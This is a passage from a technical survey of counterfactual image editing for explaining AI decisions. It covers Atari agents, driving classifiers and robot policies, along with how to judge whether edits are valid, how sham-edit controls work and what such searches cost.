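| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% / 20% | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 46% / 20% | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% / 18% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.011 / 6.180 |
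| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% / 17% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.011 / 0.020 |

The newer method did better on every measure. The action-change rates matter most, because a frame that does not produce the intended action does not explain the agent's choice. The Space Invaders agents have six actions, so choosing at random would give the intended one about 17% of the time, and the older method did hardly better than that. The newer method still failed in 30% to 54% of cases. One likely reason is that the generator learns to satisfy D_cls, which only approximates the agent.

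The test itself may also have lowered the scores. These agents normally see four successive frames, which show how objects are moving. Huber and colleagues generated one frame and gave the agent four copies of it, so nothing in the edited scene appeared to move.

The proximity scores are less informative. They are all above 0.99, partly because a game frame is mostly background and moving a ghost alters few pixels. For the Pacman agent rewarded for survival, more than half the colour values changed, but the average change was only about 1 out of 255, so most of the changes were probably too faint to see.

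These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the approach has seen little use beyond games. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers had applied counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as Atari and grid worlds. Both methods also need a short list of distinct actions, so an investigator studying a robot arm would first have to divide its continuous movements into categories, such as "close the gripper" and "keep it open".

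### A changed picture without a named change

Both generators take an action as input and return a whole picture. The process doesn't specify a visual concept, so a person has to compare the original and generated frames and describe the difference. In one Pacman example, the agent does not take the shortest route to a pill, but it would in the generated frame, which has no ghost. A viewer can reasonably conclude that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

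When several things in an image change together, it is harder to tell which one changed the action. Olson and colleagues highlight the altered pixels in colour, but the highlights don't show whether an object's position, shape or colour was responsible. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, the highlights were hard to interpret because the climber stays at one height on the screen while the building moves.

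The generators can also learn features that accompany an action without causing it. In one Crazy Climber example, where the target action is climbing up, the generated frame shows the climber's legs ready for vertical movement. This leg position may influence the agent, but it may also be common in "up" frames because the climber was already going up. A generator trained on a robot's experience might learn that images labelled "close the gripper" usually show a gripper around a mug. If it were then used to find what would make the robot close its gripper, it could move the gripper to the mug, and the investigator would learn nothing about glass.

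A set of generated frames can still reveal more than one frame can, because an object that never changes across many frames is evidence that the agent ignores it. When the Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship, the ship never moved in any of its counterfactual frames. Huber and colleagues' method also left the ship unchanged for this agent but altered it for the normal one.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses another kind of generator, a "reverse world model", which works backwards from the desired next state to an earlier one. The user specifies the action the agent should have taken, and the model generates the scene in which the agent should have preferred that action. This method has the same limitation, because it also produces a complete scene and the user has to find the difference that matters.

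### Generators that work object by object

A generator can make the change easier to identify if it represents each object separately. STEEX, a method for driving scenes published by Jacob and colleagues in 2022, separates the image into categories such as road and car rather than into individual objects. It changes the appearance of each category but keeps the layout fixed, so it cannot test whether a car's position matters. It also needs training images in which someone has marked the category of every region.

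Its successor, *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), can move objects as well. It uses a generator that builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", elliptical regions that each tend to correspond to one element of the scene. Five numbers give a blob's centre, size, proportions and rotation, and a separate list of numbers, its style, describes its appearance. The generator learned to divide scenes this way from unlabelled driving images. OCTET can also add or remove an object by changing a blob's size, because a blob with a size of zero or less does not appear.

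To explain a decision about a real photograph, OCTET first finds the blobs that reproduce it. An encoder makes an initial estimate, and an optimisation then improves the match, both in the picture itself and in the features that the decision model extracts from it. Without this last requirement, the reconstruction might look right but lead to a different decision before anyone had edited it. OCTET then solves

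minimise over all φₖ, ψₖ: L_decision + λ Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ(original)‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ(original)‖₁)

Here φₖ is the position and shape of blob k and ψₖ is its style. L_decision measures how far the decision model's output for the new image is from the target decision. The remaining terms add up the absolute changes to each blob, which favours solutions that alter only a few blobs. An investigator can restrict the search to positions, styles or a single object.

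Zemni and colleagues applied OCTET to a neural network that predicts from a single photograph whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Moving the car in front closer or further away affected the network's predictions for "forward" and "stop". When OCTET could change only styles, it altered brake lights instead, so the network used both distance and brake lights. For "left", the network relied on the absence of a continuous line on the road. In one scene, turning on the brake lights of a different car was also enough to change the prediction to "stop". Zemni and colleagues had not expected this and thought it worth investigating.

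STEEX was less precise on the same questions. It tended to restyle every car in the scene even when only one mattered, and its images were less realistic. With suitable settings, both methods could change the decision in nearly every case. This rate is far higher than in the Atari results, but the tasks differ. The driving network outputs yes or no, and OCTET uses the network's gradients to adjust the image until the output changes, so it needs access to the network's internal calculations.

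These findings concern a network that classifies photographs, not a policy that steers a car. OCTET also only partly names a concept. It identifies an object and whether its position or style changed, but "style" combines paint colour, brake lights and everything else about its appearance. If the object were a mug, OCTET could not separate its material from its colour.

### Faster edits for image classifiers

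More recent methods of this kind mostly use diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Guiding those steps towards a chosen decision is slow. Changes made while the image is very noisy can be large but tend to spread, whereas those made when it is nearly clean stay local but may be too weak to alter the decision.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one intermediate level throughout the edit. At each of up to 15 updates, a second network predicts the clean image in a single step, and the method uses the classifier's gradients to adjust it. Masks confine the changes to the regions that affect the classifier's decision, and editing stops once the target class reaches a probability of 85%. FiRe produced 1,000 edited face images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest recent method, and at least 99.9% of its edits changed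 the classifier's decision. Each dataset needs its own image model, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four processors.

DiDAE, presented by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, addresses the problem of naming the change. A large pretrained vision network turns the image into a list of numbers, z, and a dictionary contains directions in which z can move, ideally one per concept. An edit is a single addition,

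z′ = z + δv

where v is the chosen direction and δ the distance. A diffusion model then draws the image that corresponds to z′. This requires no gradients and is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods. It can change a person's hair colour while leaving their gender and make-up alone, although the three are correlated in the training data.

DiDAE can align a direction with a concept if labelled examples of it are available. Otherwise, a person has to work out what a direction means by looking at the edits, and automatically generated names can mislead. In a test with photographs of railway cars, the direction named "bin" changed the body of the car, and the one named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general.

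FiRe's published tests cover only classifiers of faces and chest X-rays, and DiDAE's cover image classifiers and general vision networks, so neither set includes a robot policy. FiRe's stopping rule depends on the probability of a target class. A policy that outputs continuous movements has no target class, so FiRe would need something like the tolerance ε in DFA. Both methods also edit one image at a time, but a robot may need matching edits for several cameras and for every moment of a run.

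### Written instructions to an image editor

Researchers working with physical robots have used a simpler method. Google DeepMind's researchers describe the change in words and give the instruction to a general-purpose image editor. RoboART, a system by Majumdar and colleagues, does this with the company's Imagen 3 model. One of its prompts begins, "Add a large black trash can at the edge of the pink mat". Much of the rest lists what must stay the same, including the objects on the mat, their poses and the lighting. The prompt also includes an instruction not to cover any of the objects.

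The investigator names the change in advance, so nobody has to guess what it was. The editor needs no access to the policy and no training on the robot's images. However, it has no information about which changes the policy is sensitive to, so someone has to list the edits to try. Majumdar and colleagues chose twelve changes to lighting, table colour, table height and nearby objects or people. For each change, they edited images from the start of a run. A second model chose the best of four attempts at each edit and discarded the failures, leaving 100 edited images per change.

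The editor may make only part of the requested change, or change other things too. Majumdar and colleagues report that when their editor altered the lighting, it did not alter the shadows as real lights would. Their prompt also prohibited the trash can from covering other objects, whereas the objects they placed near the robot in the matching physical tests partly hid some of the others. Image edits also cannot represent invisible changes, such as a heavier mug that looks the same.

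When a robot has several cameras, the edited images also need to be consistent with each other. RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, using the same prompt. Each edited image looks plausible by itself, but the geometry of the trash cans doesn't match between the two. A policy that combines both views therefore receives an impossible scene, and its reaction might have little to do with trash cans.

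The Gemini Robotics Team's later system, built on the video model Veo 2, makes only one edit, using an image editor to change the overhead view. In one example, the edit adds a pink brush to a scene with a banana. A version of Veo 2 trained for the purpose then generates the side view and the two wrist views from the edited image. Another version predicts every later image in all four views as the robot moves, so the policy can complete an eight-second run in the edited scene.

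The generated views can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, because the overhead image does not show the far side of the brush or the underside of its handle, and the model has to invent them for the wrist cameras. In this example, the Gemini Robotics Team also changed the instruction from picking up the banana to picking up the brush, but the policy reached for the banana. Since both the image and the instruction had changed, this run alone cannot show which change the policy failed to handle. An investigator could separate the two by adding the brush but keeping the old instruction.

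Two studies of driving models automate the choice of edit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), an object detector lists what is in the front camera's image, a model that handles both images and text proposes at most one change, and an image editor makes it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. The test removes the object that the model gave as its reason, such as a pedestrian it says it is braking for, and runs the model again with the record of the car's recent movement unchanged. To judge the size of the resulting change in the planned path, the study compares it with the change when the cameras show nothing.

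## When is an edited image a fair test of the policy?

Suppose an investigator edits a camera image so that a glass mug looks ceramic, and the policy's action changes. The policy may have reacted to the new material or to an editing error, such as a blurred handle, a shift in the table's colour or a faint trace across the whole image. Before drawing any conclusion about glass, the investigator needs to know whether the edited image shows the intended scene without such errors.

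### Two meanings of "validity"

Papers use the word "validity" for two properties. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tests a network that finds seals in photographs. The paper's "prediction validity" is the share of edited images in which the network no longer finds any seals. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) edits street photographs to learn what makes a place look safe. It accepts an edit as valid if the edited image still shows the same place, differs only in the intended area, looks realistic and shows a plausible version of the intended change.

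For a robot, the first property corresponds to the action-change rate, the share of generated images on which the policy switches to the intended action. The second is image validity. An image is valid if it makes only the requested change and shows a scene the robot could encounter.

Edited images can change a robot's actions at a high rate without being valid tests of its policy. Adversarial examples are the clearest proof, because they alter a network's output through changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose, in a simplified policy, that one number in the action is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image, and that the weights all have the same size but differ in sign. If every value moves up or down at random by one step out of 255, the effects mostly cancel. Moving each value by the same amount in the direction that raises the sum makes the effects add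 up, so the total change is about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as large as for a typical random change. Neither change to the image is visible. Real policies are more complicated than a weighted sum, but a search that follows a network's gradients can find similar changes.

Olson and colleagues warn against judging a counterfactual game frame by the probability that the agent gives to the target action, because this probability can also be high for adversarial examples and for frames that a person would immediately recognise as impossible in the game. They also tried an existing method that edits individual pixels. They searched extensively for good settings, but the method's Atari frames either looked identical to the originals or contained snow-like speckles.

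An unchanged action doesn't make an image invalid, either. If a flawless edit turns the mug ceramic and the policy still misses it, changing the material is not enough to fix the failure. Discarding such images as unsuccessful would leave only the evidence that supports the suspected cause.

### What the image has to get right

The requested change must actually appear in the edited image. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased objects from 100 photographs and asked vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, whether the objects were there. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the edited images, perhaps because of traces such as its shadow. Leaving out those 20 lowered the average measured effect of the edit from 0.274 to 0.228. In a robot test, if a distractor is only half erased, the policy might keep making the same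 mistake, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the distractor was harmless.

An edit should change nothing unrelated to the feature being tested. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that a recent method altered until a classifier identified it as a bulbul. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. A viewer may attribute the new classification to whichever change they expected to matter. Small differences in how the original image is described can also introduce extra changes. In an example from *Causal-Adapter* (2025), an edit that makes a man look old adds glasses under one description but not under another.

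Some unrelated changes are invisible. Many editors work on a compressed version of the image, and converting it back weakens fine detail even outside the edited area. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested how this affects detectors of AI-generated images by restoring the original pixels outside the edited area and keeping the generated content inside it. The accuracy of 14 detectors and two commercial services fell towards chance, so they had relied on the loss of fine detail rather than on the generated content. A robot policy could also be sensitive to this loss, even though it isn't trained to detect it.

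The scene must also be physically possible. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) includes this rule in the prompt for the model that writes its editing instructions. The rule allows a firefighter holding a guitar instead of a hose, but not a firefighter made of water. A badly placed edit might leave a mug hovering above a robot's table. An engineer would learn little from the policy's reaction about how it responds to mugs in a kitchen.

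An edited image should show the physical consequences of the change. The lighting edits by Majumdar and colleagues fall short because they leave the shadows as they were under the old lights. The same problem arises when an editor changes a glass mug to a ceramic one. Light passes through glass and can leave a bright patch on the table, whereas a ceramic mug casts a solid shadow. If the editor redraws only the mug, the ceramic mug keeps the glass mug's shadow.

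An edit must be consistent across cameras and successive images. The trash can breaks this rule because its shape differs between the overhead and wrist views. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene, made by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. Every camera's view could then come from the same edited model. Inconsistency over time is just as harmful. If the mug's handle shifts slightly between edited images, a policy that uses several images to judge motion may react as though the mug were moving.

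Finally, many tests count any large departure from the policy's original action as a fault, which is fair only if the edit leaves the correct action unchanged. Like DFA's comparison with a demonstration, this approach works for changes of colour but not for most changes of position, such as the change in table height that Majumdar and colleagues tested.

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask whether each edit should change the model's answer. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights should leave the answer as "car", because the tyres and windscreen are enough to identify it. They call this valid invariance. In a robot test, the investigator should decide what action to expect before running the policy, because it is easy to justify whatever the policy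 does.

### Changing one thing or everything that follows from it

The requirement to leave everything else alone can conflict with the requirement to change whatever would follow from the edit. In one image from *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), removing a television also removes an LED's pink glow on the surrounding wall. The paper treats this as an unwanted change outside the target region, but if the LED is part of the television, the glow should disappear too.

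Sobieski and colleagues take the strict side. Their method may change only a region chosen in advance. If R equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the edited image x′ must satisfy

(1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

where x is the original and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Every pixel outside the region therefore keeps its original value. For the jay, they make one edit limited to the head and another limited to the body. If the head edit alone changes the classifier's answer, then the change must have come from something in the head.

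A person can draw the region, or a program can choose it. The program scores each pixel's influence on the classifier, adds up the scores within small squares, and selects squares from the highest score down until they cover a set share of the image. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels and a share of 5%, it selected the head in a photograph of a squirrel.

Restricting an edit to one region does not restrict it to one concept, though. Within the outline of a mug, a generator could change the colour, the gloss and the shape of the handle together. The constraint would then narrow the explanation to the mug, but not to its material. It would also leave the bright patch on the table unchanged, because the patch lies outside the outline.

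The method in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) instead also changes whatever the edit would affect. A vision-language model lists the concepts in an image and draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to those it influences. When the investigator changes one concept, the model infers new values for all the concepts it affects, directly or indirectly. An image generator then makes those changes and is meant to preserve the rest of the image. In one example, changing the weather from rainy to dry also dries a person's hair.

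A test on 150 images of faces and everyday scenes compared this method with two standard ways of editing. A vision-language model checked whether each image showed the expected concept values, and the new method scored 0.81 on average, against 0.77 and 0.71 for the others. It also changed the images less, averaging 0.19 against 0.48 and 0.21 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look.

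These scores depend on a model's guess at the graph. The expected values come from the same guess, so an edit that follows a mistaken graph could still score well. The prompt also excludes concepts related to lighting or posture, which is a problem for robots. A mug's shadow, for example, would be missing from the graph unless an investigator rewrote the prompt to include it.

Even a correct causal graph does not fully determine the edited image. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that a causal graph and observational data (images collected without intervening in the scene) are generally not enough to identify the distribution of counterfactual images. For example, photographs of young and old people don't establish how one particular person would look at seventy. The paper instead proposes a method that guarantees only that its images are consistent with the true causal relations.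 The same problem arises when editing images to test a robot policy, since a ceramic version of a glass mug could be white and glossy or brown and rough. It is therefore safer to test the policy on several versions than to rely on one.

The choice between the two kinds of edit depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know whether the policy responds to the mug's own appearance should change only the mug. Finding out what the policy would do with a real ceramic mug there requires changing the shadow too. Making both edits gives more information than making either alone. If the strict edit restores the correct action, changing the mug's appearance was enough. If only the fuller edit restores it, the bright patch on the table contributed, and a third edit that changes just the patch can show whether that change is enough by itself.

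### How investigators check the edits

Majumdar and colleagues make four attempts at each edit and use a vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, as a critic to choose among them. It receives the original image, the candidates and the editing instruction, and checks whether any candidate accurately shows the requested change. If none does, the system discards the image.

This removes obvious failures, but the critic is asked about one original image and its candidates, so it does not test whether the overhead and wrist views agree. The faulty shadows and mismatched trash cans remained despite the critic. *EditInspector* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, detected significant flaws in edited images with a balanced accuracy of only 65.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on flawed and unflawed images, so guessing would give 50%. A separate method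 that looks for damaged or missing objects reached 64%. The two made different mistakes, and an ideal combination of their answers would have reached 86.8%. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests using more than one kind of check.

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) argues that a single quality score from a vision-language model is an unreliable measure of an edit. It asks the model for two lists instead: the parts of the instruction that the edit failed to carry out, and the visible changes that nobody requested. An edit that left the mug as glass and one that made it ceramic but recoloured the table might get the same score. The lists would show which error each edit contains, so the investigator could rewrite the instruction to address it.

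Ding and colleagues introduced explanation-driven counterfactual testing to check whether the reasons a vision-language model gives for its answers are the real ones. The vision-language model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer. A language model then picks a visual feature from the explanation and writes an instruction to change it, and an image editor makes the change. For example, if the vision-language model said that an object was a racket because of its strings, the test replaces the strings with a solid surface and asks the question again.

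The 2025 version did not check the edited images automatically. In the 2026 version, Ding and colleagues added an automatic test of where the image changed. Two vision models outline the target object, and a program compares the original with the edited image after correcting for small shifts. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. Each failed edit is retried once. About a fifth of them then pass, and the rest are discarded. On 128 edits, the test agreed with one human annotator in 90% of cases and with the other in 95%. The annotators agreed with each other in 87%.

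For a robot policy, these limits would be too loose. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the outlined mug covers 5% of them, an edit could pass with about 250 changed pixels on the mug and more than 14,000 elsewhere. The test also measures only where the image changed, so a mug that became metal instead of ceramic might pass.

Discarding failed edits can leave gaps in the test set. If an editor often fails on transparent objects, for instance, few of the remaining images will contain them, and readers will learn little about how the policy responds to glass. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* reports the share of planned edits that produced an acceptable image, which at least lets readers see such gaps.

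Ding and colleagues also measured how much the choice of editor affects the results. The table gives the share of edits after which Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tested model in every case, gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited image. The language model in the second column chose the feature, wrote the editing instruction and judged the responses.

| Version | Language model | FLUX editor | Gemini editor |
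|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-235B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Changing the editor moved the score by at most 0.03, while changing the language model moved it by 0.06 to 0.12. Ding and colleagues suggest that the choice of editor may matter little once editors are good enough. That is plausible for an average over many questions, but individual images may still be flawed. Two editors can share a weakness, such as leaving shadows unchanged, and a robot policy may be sensitive to details that hardly affect a verbal answer.

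The most direct check is to make the physical change, photograph the scene and compare the policy's responses to the photograph and the edited image. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar with a detector that measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy. Their predictions of the policy's success rates were no more accurate on average with real photographs of the changed scenes than with edited images. But they had only about 20 real photographs for each change, against 100 edited images, so this is weak evidence that the gap between real and edited images is small.

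### Sham edits

A sham edit measures how strongly the policy reacts to the editing process itself. The editor regenerates the same region of the image but leaves the concept unchanged, for example by redrawing the glass mug as a glass mug. The sham edit serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

Action drift is the size of the change in the policy's predicted action between an original image and its edited version. Suppose that editing the mug to look ceramic causes a drift of 0.30, and the sham edit causes a drift of 0.25. Most of the 0.30 may then come from editing artefacts rather than from the change in material.

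It is tempting to subtract one figure from the other and attribute the remaining 0.05 to the material. But drift records how far the action moved, not in which direction. Suppose the drift is the sum of the absolute sideways and forward changes, and the sham edit moves the action 0.25 to the left. The real edit could produce its drift of 0.30 in either of these ways:

| Effect of the real edit | Drift from the original | Difference from the sham |
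|---|---|---|
| 0.25 left and 0.05 forward | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 right | 0.30 | 0.55 |

In the first case, the material appears to make little difference. In the second, it makes a large one that the artefacts partly hid. The better comparison is therefore between the policy's actions on the two edited images:

|a(real edit) − a(sham edit)|

Several sham edits are needed because editors produce a different image each time. They show how much the action varies when only the artefacts differ. If the real edit's effect is no larger than that variation, it is poor evidence about the material. Sham edits can also lead the investigator to underestimate the artefacts in the real edit, because an editor asked to redraw glass as glass might return the region almost untouched.

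### Studies that use such controls

Several recent studies of vision-language models include comparable controls. Mohammad and Younis tested two models with placebo edits that regenerated object-sized patches of background. They measured the change in the log-odds of the answer "yes", which is log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of "yes". The placebos moved the log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, whereas erasing the object the question asked about moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. Erasing the object also had little effect on the answer to an unrelated question, whether the scene was indoors. Artefacts therefore explain only a small part of their result. The gap between real and placebo edits may be smaller in a robot test, since changing a mug's material is usually a subtler edit than erasing an object. The placebos also left the object unedited, so they did not measure the effect of redrawing it.

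The control effect can be much larger. In *Seeing the Edit* (2026), models judge whether a photograph has been edited and point to the region they cite as evidence. The test fills in that region and has the model judge the image again. For one model, this reversed the verdict in 76.6% of cases, but filling in a randomly placed region of the same shape reversed it in 36.9%. The baseline for both figures was the image saved again with nothing removed. Without the random-region control, the cited region's effect would have appeared almost twice as large as it was.

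*What Generation Knows* (2026) matches the amount of change more closely. It finds the region that a meaningful edit altered most, then produces a control image with the same average strength of pixel change in that region, but without moving, deforming or redrawing the subject. This tests whether the model responds to any sufficiently strong change. However, the control is made by a different process from the edit, so it may lack the traces the editor leaves.

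In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with those traces directly for text. They study reward models, which score language models' answers. To learn whether a reward model favours a positive tone, they ask a language model to rewrite a text with the opposite tone. But the language model also corrects typing errors, which may raise the score. They therefore have it rewrite the new version back to the original tone, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both lack the errors, so the corrections cancel out.

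Applied to a robot, the method would turn the glass mug ceramic and then turn the result back into glass. With E for the editor and x for the original image, the comparison is

a(E(E(x, ceramic), glass)) − a(E(x, ceramic))

This avoids the sham edit that changes almost nothing, because the editor has to redraw the glass. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the change, and they must add to the score independently of the property under study. Image edits could break the first assumption if the editor adds bright highlights only when it draws ceramic. They could break the second if a blurred edge changes the policy's actions on a glass mug but not on a ceramic one. The guarantee also applies to an average over many examples, so it gives less support to an explanation of one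 failed grasp.

None of these control studies tests a robot policy on edited camera images. Such a test also needs a control for chance differences between runs. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) edits the weights of the policy π0.5 instead of its images, and compares the edited and unedited versions in a simulator from identical starting scenes. Runs differ even with matching random seeds, so the study also reruns the unedited policy, and policies with identical edits, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. A rollout on edited images needs the same repetition, and its sham version needs a regenerated mug in every image the policy receives.

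## How much does the search cost, and how can it be reduced?

The amount of work a search takes depends on how many edited scenes it covers and how much work it takes to test each one. Testing a scene can involve making the edited images, computing the policy's actions for them, and running the robot. The number of possible scenes grows much faster than the list of concepts, so even a short list can produce too many scenes to test them all.

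### Counting the edits

VIMA, the simulated tabletop used by Peng and colleagues, has up to four objects: one to pick up, a goal object to put it on, and two distractors. Each object has one of 29 shapes and one of 81 colours. An edit to a single concept value can give an object any of 28 other shapes or 80 other colours. With all four objects present, the number of such edits is

4 × (28 + 80) = 432

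An edit to two values can change two shapes, two colours, or one shape and one colour. There are 6 ways to choose two of the four shapes, 6 ways to choose two of the four colours, and 16 ways to choose one of each. The number of pairs is therefore

6 × 28² + 6 × 80² + 16 × 28 × 80 = 4,704 + 38,400 + 35,840 = 78,944

A search of every combination would cover

(29 × 81)⁴ = 2,349⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹³ scenes

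By comparison, 2D Navigation has only 16 combinations when both the goal and a distractor are present, because each has one of four colours. A program can try all of them. In VIMA, it can try every change to one value and perhaps every pair of changes, but it needs some way to narrow the search to find a failure that requires changes to four or five values.

### What each test costs

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and cost of editing thousands of photographs with the image editor Qwen-Image-3.0 to train and test vision-language models. The 5,079 attempts took 16.94 hours with two processes running in parallel, or about 12 seconds per attempt. They cost about 643 RMB (roughly 90 US dollars), or 0.13 RMB each.

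The editor succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, but a later check by a vision-language model left only 2,959 usable images, 58.3% of the total. Each usable image therefore took about 21 seconds and cost 0.22 RMB. A search through a fixed list of concepts might have a lower yield, because Sun and colleagues had a model choose, for each photograph, a change that a single local edit could make.

Querying a policy is much faster. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured action drift in two simulated tasks under changes such as new lighting or an added distractor. They computed 26,125 samples for one task and 44,000 for the other in about 15 minutes on an A2000, a small graphics processor. Even if the 15 minutes covered only the smaller set, each sample took about 34 milliseconds.

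Physical runs are the slowest part. When Majumdar and colleagues collected extra training data for their grasping robot, roughly 100 runs took about an hour, or about 36 seconds each. Resetting the table would add to that.

The table applies these rates to VIMA's search space, with one query, one editing attempt or one physical run per scene.

| Search | Scenes | Policy queries | Image edits | Physical runs |
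|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed | 432 | 15 seconds | 1.4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Two values changed | 78,944 | 45 minutes | 11 days | 33 days |
| Every combination | 3 × 10¹³ | 33,000 years | 12 million years | 35 million years |

The image edits would cost about 55 RMB for the single changes and 10,000 RMB for the pairs.

Running a real robot on edited images would require far more edits. A run of 240 actions with a new image after every eight needs 30 edited images per camera. With the editing split between two workers, each edit took about 24 seconds. The edits within a run cannot happen in parallel because each new image depends on the robot's previous movement. One run would therefore take 12 minutes of editing, and 432 runs would take 3.6 days.

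Repeating every run ten times to allow for chance would raise this to 36 days. Trying each edit once and repeating only the successful ones takes less time. However, if the right edit restores success in only 80% of runs, a single trial will miss it one time in five.

### Brute force, with removals first

Peng and colleagues avoided most of these costs by working in simulation, where they could search by brute force. The program was also given the order of the objects in the list, which they call privileged access to object ordering. They acknowledge that this approach may not be practical elsewhere.

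Their one shortcut is to remove an object before trying different colours and shapes for it. If the policy behaves the same without the object, the program skips that object's 108 single edits. In VIMA, two removals can therefore rule out both distractors and save 216 tests.

The shortcut doesn't help with the other two objects. Without the object to pick up or the goal to put it on, the robot has no task to perform, so a change in behaviour wouldn't show what caused the failure. Their 216 edits still have to be tested, so the total is 218 tests instead of 432. The saving is larger for pairs, because ruling out the distractors reduces their number from 78,944 to 16,144.

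The shortcut can also rule out an object that matters. If either of two distractors is enough to confuse the policy, removing only one may not change the behaviour, so the program would dismiss both. Removing them together would reveal the problem and takes only one more test. A policy that learned to rely on a blue bowl at the back of the table is a harder case. It might fail both with a red bowl and with no bowl, so the removal test would not show that turning the red bowl blue restores success.

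### Starting from a scene that works

An investigator can also shorten the list by comparing the failed scene with one where the policy succeeds. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It finds a similar image that the classifier puts in a different class, lists the objects in both images, and calculates the minimal set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other.

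A replacement's score is the distance between the two concepts in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a truck should score lower than replacing it with a tree. The score for inserting or deleting an object is the distance from its concept to the top of the database. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to match two lists with the lowest total score, finds the best set of edits without trying every possible match. An image editor then makes the edits one at a time until the classifier changes its answer.

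If two VIMA scenes each have four objects in the same positions, they can differ in at most eight concept values. Copying values from the successful scene therefore leaves at most eight single edits and 28 pairs to test. This greatly reduces the search, but it excludes every colour and shape that the successful scene doesn't contain, and the smallest restoring edit may use one of them.

Spanos and colleagues compared three ways to order the edits and found that the one needing the fewest edits depended on the classifier being tested. The classifiers labelled photographs of roads according to whether a car should stop or move. In the first method, a vision-language model chose the next edit for each image. The second followed a ranking based on the whole dataset, and the third combined the two. DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, needed an average of 4.8, 5.4 and 5.2 edits, respectively,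 to change its answer. When the vision-language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the classifier, the averages were 3.1, 2.7 and 2.4.

Distance in WordNet reflects how people organise concepts, which may have little to do with what a network responds to. In one road scene, removing the car ahead was enough to change Claude's answer from "stop" to "move", and people agreed with the change. Changing DenseNet's answer took six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building.

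Image flaws also build up, because each edit starts from the previous edited image. The 31 people surveyed thought DenseNet's answer should have changed after 2.2 edits on average, but it changed after 5.2. They judged only about 60% of its images free of serious flaws, so some of the late changes may have been caused by damaged images. An investigator using this method on a robot should undo the earlier edits one by one to see which are needed.

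Group testing could save more time by changing several concepts at once. Suppose a failed scene and a successful one differ in eight values, and only one of them has to change for the policy to succeed. The investigator changes four, sees whether the policy succeeds, and continues with the half that contains the cause. This takes three tests, whereas changing the values one at a time could take up to seven.

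Testing the changes in halves fails when success requires two changes from different halves, because neither half works by itself. The investigator then has to test groups that mix changes from both halves. Changes within a group can also cancel each other out, and large edits give the image editor more chances to make mistakes.

### Gradients and educated guesses

Peng and colleagues suggest replacing trial and error with gradient descent, although they did not try it. VIMA's concept list contains 4 × (29 + 81) = 440 numbers, each either zero or one. If the program allowed values in between, such as 0.7 yellow and 0.3 red for an object's colour, it could calculate how a small change in each number would affect the gap between the policy's action and the user's, and adjust all 440 together.

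This would require access to the policy's internal calculations and an image generator that gradients can pass through. The calculation also cannot trace an action's effects through the physical world, so on a real robot it would be limited to predicted actions for given images. There are other ways to miss the cause:

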